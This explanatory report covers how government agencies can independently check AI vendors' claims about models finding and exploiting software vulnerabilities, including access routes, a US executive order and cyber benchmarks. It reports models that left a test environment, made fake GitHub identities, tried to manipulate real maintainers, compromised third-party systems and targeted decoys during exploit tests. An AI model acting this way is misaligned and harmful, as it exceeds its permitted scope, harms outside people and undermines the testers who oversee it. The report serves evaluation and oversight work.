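# How government agencies can independently check claims that AI models find software vulnerabilities

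## The claims to be checked and the agencies that can check them

The companies that build the most capable AI models say their models can find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Governments act on these claims, but only a few government bodies can test them. The best-known claim dates from 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

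A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker could use to do something forbidden. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to cause a breach. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing for policymakers from the think tank IAPS, compares an exploit to a crowbar. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Once the maintainers know, they can write a patch, but users stay exposed until they install it.

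Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are separate skills. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits unaided. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see what the public evidence supported. It considered the two skills separately and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

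Anthropic's published evidence began with three examples that maintainers had already patched. The first was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's video software relies on. In the third, the model combined several vulnerabilities in Linux to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

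*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a longer post published the same day by Anthropic's own researchers, describes the method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection, then asked the model, in roughly a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. Many copies of the model then worked down the list, one file each, reading the code and running the program to test their guesses. A final copy read each finished report and screened out flaws that were real but trivial. Engineers call the tools, instructions and repeated attempts around a model a harness.

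Most of the evidence stayed private because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and publishing the rest would have revealed them to attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they offered cryptographic hashes of fifteen files, a very small part of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities claimed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash or later substitute a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company held that exact file in April. Until then, the hash proves nothing about the file's contents, and the researchers noted that the file could be empty.

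Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were mostly large technology companies. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. None of the named launch partners was a government agency. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into a tiered programme for vetted security professionals.

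The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, but he gave no figures. His claim conflicts less with Epoch AI's conclusion than it seems to, because he is talking about finding flaws and Epoch AI about exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues give him some support, because they had used Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

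### Four kinds of claim

"The model finds vulnerabilities" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

The simplest claim is a count of vulnerabilities found. To confirm it, a checker needs the individual reports. The checker must then reproduce each flaw, or a fair sample of them, remove duplicates and ask whether the maintainers accept the rest. The claim fails if many of the reports are wrong, repeated or harmless. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives two counts that are easy to confuse. About 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and the public mostly has to take their word for that number. Separately, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model had reported 23,019 flaws, rating 6,202 high or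 critical.

Reviewers had looked at 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real. The false-report share, the fraction of reported flaws that aren't real, was therefore 9.4%, which is good for an automated tool. Anthropic then projected that the full set would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. This projection holds only if the unreviewed reports resemble the reviewed ones. In April the company was sending the most severe-looking reports to human reviewers first. If it was still doing so in May, the projection is probably too high.

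Published counts can also be out of date or inconsistent. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings in September. He found 202 fixed flaws listed there, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 as patched (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of 26,153 claimed findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. This does not make the total false, but an outsider could check only about a tenth of it.

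Severity is a different claim, and a softer one. A rating of low, medium, high or critical depends on how much damage a flaw allows and how easily an attacker can reach it, and the second part turns on how people actually deploy the software. The FFmpeg flaw shows the gap: it was real, it had survived 16 years of testing, and Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The way to check a severity claim is to have people who know the software rate the flaws without seeing the model's rating. Where raters have looked, the answer has depended a good deal on who they were:

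- In April, Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. They were within one level in 98%.
- In May, reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 reports as high or critical, or 62.4%. Leaving out the false reports, that is 69% of the real flaws.
- By September, among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model put 91.5% at high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

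These are different samples, so the fall from 89% to roughly half does not show a clear trend. A drop from high to medium counts as "within one level", so the April figure makes the model's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. Maintainers may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own code. Still, an agency deciding which systems to fix first should not rely on the model's severity rating without checking it.

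A success rate on tests means little until the checker knows the number of attempts, the target, the budget and the help the model had. The most striking figure from April comes from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. According to a footnote, the target imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a malicious web page, and without its other layers of defence. The figure therefore measures skill at one stage of an attack, against a stripped-down target. The researchers also described an exploit that did escape a browser's sandboxes, but they published only hashes of their browser exploits.

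Rerunning the same test directly confirms or refutes a success rate, and testing on fresh targets shows whether it generalises. Fresh targets matter because a model may simply remember an answer. In a few Linux tests, Mythos Preview referred to already published exploitation walkthroughs. This is partly why Anthropic's team turned to zero-days, which cannot have been in the training data as known flaws. However, a hunt for zero-days produces a list of finds rather than a fixed test for comparing models. In May, some of the same researchers returned to standard tests in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

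The hardest claim to check is about what a model could do to real, defended systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formally defines this kind of capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. The model can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It had placed earlier models one level down, at "High".

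OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" this capability is cautious, and the company tightened its internal security as a result. The claim is hard to test because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes a system "hardened". An agency would have to settle both before it began. To confirm the capability, it would then need to see the model succeed repeatedly against several such systems, with their defences switched on and without human guidance. Since attacking other people's live systems is dangerous and usually illegal, the agency would need faithful copies or systems of its own.

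Refuting a claim is harder still, because a failed attempt shows only that the model did not break in with one harness and a certain amount of computing. It might succeed with a better harness or more computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models get further in its simulated attacks when given more computing. An agency could reasonably report that it tried and failed, and how much effort it made, but it could not certify that the model is incapable.

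### The agencies, and what "scanning" means

Four bodies matter most here. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the networks of US civilian agencies, so it has a great deal of government software to try a model on, which no AI company has. It has begun trying Mythos on government software, according to iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code*. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's national security systems. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also designates which AI models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capability.

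The testing centre at NIST, the US standards institute, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its older reports carry the older names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers, who can decline them, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cybersecurity. A joint taskforce called TRAINS handles work that needs other departments. It includes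 the NSA and, NIST reports, drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported its own tests of Mythos Preview and judged the model a step up from earlier ones. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

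Officials and reporters sometimes describe part of this work as scanning AI-assisted systems, which can be misread as testing the AI itself. At CISA, staff use an AI model to scan government software for suspected flaws. Testing the security of an AI service is a separate task, in which testers might try to trick a chatbot into revealing private data or to steal the model's parameters. A model could be very good at finding flaws in a tax database and still be easy to trick, so results from one kind of test can't be used to judge the other.

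### Five questions about independence

IAPS observed that most evaluations of AI cyber capabilities, including those of Mythos, rely primarily on what the developer reports. The answers to five questions determine how much a given check relies on those reports.

A company that chooses the targets can pick software that suits its model, even without meaning to. Anthropic concentrated on memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory. It gave the sensible reasons that critical software is full of these flaws and that tools can verify them automatically. But the results are weaker evidence of how well its models find other flaws, such as a badly designed login system. A company can also influence the targets indirectly. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, an academic benchmark whose development Anthropic says it supported. That support does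 not make the benchmark unfair, but an agency that uses it to compare Anthropic's models with a rival's ought to disclose the connection.

If the company that develops an AI model (the vendor) also hosts it, the vendor controls which version testers reach and how many of the model's safeguards are on. Testers don't depend on the vendor in this way if the model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download its parameters.

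It matters who ran the test, because whoever operates the harness decides how many attempts to make and which of them to report. Carlini and colleagues reported that the run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. They also disclosed that it was one of a thousand runs, that the whole search cost nearly $20,000, and that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, all of which a less scrupulous operator could have left out.

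An agency checking a claim needs to know who judged the results. For memory errors, a program can do part of the judging. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects such errors as software runs, produces the same result whether Anthropic or CISA runs it. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them proved real. No comparable tool exists for judging how severe a bug is.

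A tester who needs the vendor's permission to publish a bad result is of limited use to the public. Government testers can also face limits on publishing. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

The answers for Anthropic's claims have changed since April, though only in places.

| | Anthropic's April tests | The May review of open-source findings | Garrity's September check |
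|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who supplied the model? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who ran it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who judged the results? | AddressSanitizer, another copy of the model, and Anthropic's contractors | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | The software's maintainers, for findings they had rated |
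| Who published? | Anthropic | Anthropic | VulnCheck, working from Anthropic's ledger |

The top three rows of the table never change. Outside judges caught false reports and inflated ratings, but they see only what Anthropic's own runs produced and what it chose to pass on. They cannot tell how often the model failed, or how it would do on software that Anthropic did not pick. An agency could change those rows by running the model itself on targets it chooses. Agencies such as CISA or AISI could also read the reports of unpatched vulnerabilities in confidence and check Anthropic's count, which the public cannot do while those reports are secret.

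## How an agency gets access to the model

An agency needs access to a model to run its own tests, and most of the strongest models are available only from the company whose claims the agency wants to check. The agency can get access in four main ways, some of which leave the company with much more control than others.

### Where agencies get their models

A voluntary testing agreement usually gives an agency its earliest access to a model. CAISI, the NIST testing centre now called CAISSI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They let CAISI test models before and after release and allow testing in classified environments.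 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or missing safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do.

Signing is voluntary, so a vendor can refuse any condition, including which version of the model CAISI gets, when CAISI gets it and whether the vendor removes the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

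An agency can also open an ordinary customer account to find out what a member of the public could do with the model. But the safeguards are on, the vendor can update the model at any time, and the agency can't use a model that isn't on sale, such as Mythos Preview. Government action can also interrupt access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both for all customers. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. An agency partway through testing Fable 5 on a customer account would have lost nearly three weeks of testing time.

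Vendors offer some models only to vetted members of restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran one for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and in April began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that it could vet them and sign them up (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). The vendor normally picks the members and sets the terms, though the US government has had a growing say. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day to about 20 organisations that the government had approved. An agency that joins such a programme to defend its own systems should check whether the terms also let it publish test results.

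An agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the vendor cannot withdraw it, change it or watch the test. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with Britain's AISI, Kimi K3. But Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra are closed, so an agency can't directly test their makers' claims this way.

| Route | Safeguards | Version | Can the vendor see the prompts? |
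|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Often reduced or removed, if the vendor agrees | Often unreleased; the vendor supplies it | Possibly, if the vendor hosts the model |
| Ordinary customer account | On | The one on sale, which the vendor can update | Possibly, depending on the contract |
| Restricted programme | Set by the vendor | Chosen by the vendor | Possibly, depending on the contract |
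| Open-weight download | Only those trained into the model, which the agency can try to remove | Fixed once downloaded | No, if the agency runs the model itself |

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a second federal testing process, centred on the NSA and separate from CAISI's agreements. The section has three parts.

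Under section 3(a), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached it, in consultation with CISA's director and several White House officials. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", wording that does not entitle a developer to see its own model's assessment.

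Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development would count as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer can work with officials to choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still comply. The period ends when the partners get the model, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes it as 30 days before publication. If the partners get the model a month before the public does, a government test that uses the full thirty days starts two months before public release.

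An earlier draft allowed a longer window of 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it. The White House adviser David Sacks called shortening the window a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as requiring a licence or permit. A developer can decline to take part, and section 3 does not require it to wait for the results or act on them.

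The benchmark and the framework were due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House, but they did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

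What has come out since August comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework.
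- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

Although open models are left out, any agency can download and test one once it is public. The agency loses the chance to test it before release, which matters because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observed that the excluded models include the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Their developers seem very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review even if open models were included.

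A near-final version is more like the model the public will get, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it has a near-final version to test. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants developers to disclose any system at or above their state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development.

### The dispute over the classified benchmark

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected on the day of the signing that developers could neither see nor contest the benchmark. He wrote that they could decline the program but not the label.

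Koopman is right that the order contains no appeal. In practice, though, the NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased closed model unless someone gives it access. It can test a released model through a customer account, but the model's safeguards may then make it look weaker than it is. The order also attaches no penalty to the label, so how much Koopman's objection matters depends largely on what else the government does to companies whose models it considers dangerous.

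The export controls of 12 June suggest that it may have a considerable effect. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer and made the framework voluntary "in name only". Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both steps came before officials completed the framework in August, but the June controls still give developers good reason to care about a label they cannot challenge.

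An agency also has good reasons to keep its test tasks secret. Public tasks might end up in the next model's training data, as some published Linux walkthroughs seem to have ended up in Mythos Preview's. A developer could also train a model specifically for the tasks, or tune it to score just under the threshold. And if the NSA's tasks use unpatched flaws, publishing them would help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) grants that the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

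The NSA could publish the kinds of task, the number of attempts allowed, the tools the model gets and whether the safeguards are on, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. It could let outsiders with security clearances inspect the rest, much as the Federation of American Scientists proposed in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It could also use Anthropic's method and publish a hash of a file containing the tasks and the threshold before testing a model. If the NSA later declassified the file, anyone could confirm that officials had not changed the threshold after seeing the score. The file would need to include some random text, or an outsider could guess a short threshold and check the guess against the hash.

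Supporters of the order see the benchmark as its most valuable part. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The center may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's benchmark can do this.

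### CISA's wait for Mythos

In April 2026, CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. The NSA was already using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The NSA had access even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards.

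It is unclear why, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had contributed. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". In late May, two people familiar with the matter said that CISA had taken a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

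Other agencies were waiting too. Several of their chief information officers, who run their computer systems, blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge of cyber policy. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) quotes anonymous sources who described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and almost no guidance on how to use the model. "Nobody briefed us," one said. Some of the officers were learning about the model from Anthropic, which sold it and had held its own briefings for them in early May.

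One of the same sources, however, said that the cyber office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, and that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet". Agencies would still have to confirm the flaws it reported and decide what to do about them. The office did not respond to a request for comment.

By early June, officials were discussing whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans across the government. Washington Technology reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) that a White House official called access "imminent". On 17 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency had had access for about a week but still had no clear guidance from the White House. The executive order had meanwhile given CISA the job of helping other agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks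 get covered models "where appropriate".

Any independent check that CISA has made of Anthropic's claims about the model therefore dates from June or later.

### How the form of access changes the result

"Full access" could mean several things, and the details can change a test result a great deal. For example, safeguards can make a model refuse tasks it could do, and testers score those refusals as failures unless they count them separately. Suppose a model with its safeguards on solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40%, but without safeguards it might solve none of the refused tasks or all of them, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. This range assumes that the safeguards did not weaken any of the answers the model did give.

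An agency that wants to measure capability should therefore ask for a version without safeguards. It should also test the ordinary version to learn what a customer could get the model to do. Removing safeguards is risky, however. In July, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without important cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and tried to manipulate real software maintainers. AISI does not fully understand why the models left the test environment, and it is building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Until a tester has such controls, it should run models without safeguards only on a network with no internet connection.

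The vendor may also serve a different checkpoint from the one the agency thinks it is testing. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters from one point in training, and a vendor can put a new one behind the same product name. Testers should record the version identifier, date and settings of every run, and ask the vendor to keep the version fixed until they finish. But on a hosted service, they have to trust the identifier the vendor reports. If they hold the parameters, they can compute a hash of the file to confirm that every run used the same one.

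Where that isn't possible, testers can rerun a fixed set of tasks every few days and look for a jump in the score, though this catches only large changes. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error (a measure of chance variation) is 5 percentage points for one run and about 7 for the difference between two independent runs. A change would have to reach roughly 14 points, or two standard errors, before the testers could be fairly confident it was real.

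Usage limits can hide a capability. Vendors cap how many requests a customer can send per minute and how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, the customer can process. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, one run in a thousand found the worst flaw. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an agency that can make a thousand runs has a 63% chance of finding the flaw, because 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. An agency limited to 50 runs has a 5% chance, and if it finds nothing, it could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had exaggerated.

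To fix this, the agency can agree on a budget with the vendor before the test and report the score at several levels of spending. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a minimum for what the model can do. The 30-day window in the executive order limits the test in the same way, since a slow connection reduces the number of attempts the agency can make in that time.

When the vendor hosts the model, the prompts and any code the agency scans pass through computers that the vendor runs or rents. For a government system, this could expose private source code and a list of its unpatched flaws. A vendor that keeps the prompts could also train its next model on them, which would spoil the agency's tests. A contract can forbid the vendor to store or train on the material, but the agency would struggle to detect a breach. Section 3(b) of the order provides for confidentiality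 and nondisclosure requirements but does not specify who may see an agency's prompts.

Running the model on government hardware is the stronger protection. This is simple with an open-weight model if the agency has enough computing power. With a closed model, the vendor has to agree to install the model's parameters there, which is a lot to ask because they are its main asset. If the agency can't run the model itself, it can keep its most sensitive code away from hosted models and save some test tasks for later ones. It should assume that a vendor may know any task sent to that vendor's servers.

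The developer may release a different version of the model from the one the agency tested. It can keep training the model after handing it over, and it will usually add safeguards before launch. The agency should therefore repeat its tests after release, which CAISI's agreements allow. It should run at least some of these tests through an ordinary account that does not identify it as a government tester, so that it tests the version the public uses.

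If the score has fallen, the testers can only tell whether the model itself changed or the safeguards are blocking it by running the same tasks on the released model with its safeguards off. For a closed model, they need the vendor's cooperation again to do this.

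## Testing a model on prepared targets

Agencies usually test a model by having it attack a prepared target, which is a program or network that the testers have built or selected in advance. Each target has a fixed goal and a reliable way to tell whether the model reached it. The vendor supplies the model, but the agency chooses the targets, runs the tests and judges the results.

Government laboratories use three kinds of prepared target.

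| | What the model gets | What counts as success | What claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A small system with a weakness built in | Retrieving a hidden string | A success rate for one hacking skill |
| Exploit-development benchmark | A real flaw that the maintainers have already patched | An exploit that passes automatic checks | A success rate for turning known flaws into exploits |
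| Cyber range | A simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal through many steps | Part of a claim about attacks on real, defended systems |

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the testers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. If the model returns the right string, it has succeeded, and nobody has to judge its work.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks. They cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest suits someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. The highest, "expert", typically calls for ten or more years in the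 field.

AISI uses a simple harness. The model issues a command, receives the output and uses it to choose the next command, until it finds the flag or runs out of tokens. AISI usually allows five attempts at each task and reports the average success rate.

In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Anthropic had no influence over the choice of tasks, so the result is good independent evidence that the model has hacking skill.

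The exact percentage is less reliable. AISI uses 70 of its tasks for comparisons over time, and only eight of those are expert tasks. With five attempts at each of the eight, one extra success raises the score by 2.5 percentage points. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview's own two scores, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so these figures don't show which model is better.

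The token budget affects the score too. AISI also runs its tasks with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain the most from extra tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, limits capture-the-flag tasks to 1 million "weighted" tokens, counting output in full and input at a fraction. Because the two agencies set different limits and count tokens differently, their percentages are not comparable.

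Each capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation and is known in advance to contain a weakness. A real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines, so scores on these tasks are weak evidence of whether a model can sustain one.

### Exploit-development benchmarks

In an exploit-development benchmark, testers give the model a known flaw instead of having it search for one, and measure how far it gets in building an exploit. Both CAISI and AISI have relied on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley built it from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in the Chrome browser (*ExploitBench*, 2026). For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch, which shows roughly where the mistake is.

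The benchmark awards up to 16 milestones, which fall into five stages:

1. The model's code reaches the lines that the patch changed.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the vulnerable version of V8 but not the fixed one.
3. It gains control over memory inside V8's own sandbox.
4. It reads or writes memory outside that sandbox.
5. It takes over the program and runs code of the attacker's choosing, which is called arbitrary code execution.

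A program checks every milestone, with no human or AI judge. For example, to check that an exploit can read any part of memory, the grader writes a random number somewhere outside the sandbox, gives the exploit the address and checks whether it returns that number. The number changes every time, so memorising an answer doesn't help. The model can alter its own copy of V8, but the grader uses an untouched one.

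Anthropic's Firefox experiment left out the browser's sandbox. ExploitBench keeps all of V8's normal defences on, which makes it a more realistic test of exploit writing. But it runs V8 as a standalone program, so a model that reaches the last stage has not shown that it can break out of the whole Chrome browser.

In May, Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own command-line tool. CAISI then rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software. In its runs, Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of all milestones, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. These results support the claim that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, and they come from runs that Anthropic did not control.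 But Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, so somebody should repeat the comparison on other flaws.

CAISI gives each of these scores a margin of about plus or minus one point. That margin seems to cover only how much the score varies when the model is rerun on the same 41 flaws. Mythos Preview completes the task on some flaws and falls well short on others, so a different set of 41 could easily change its score by five points.

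The testers must also decide when a run ends. Lee and Brumley stop it after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one command. They rejected a time limit because it would penalise a model running on slow servers, and a cost limit because it would penalise an expensive model. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses ExploitBench to study how the way an agent is run affects its score, notes that a model may also stop early, stating that it has finished or can get no further. The harness can accept this or prompt the model to continue. CAISI ran the benchmark with a setting called AutoNudge, which, judging by its name, prompts the model to continue.

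A score also doesn't show how the model got its answer. OpenAI disclosed that agents running ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark, had compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test that used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. Testers who look only at the final score could mistake a stolen answer for a working exploit, so they also need to read the logs.

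### Cyber ranges

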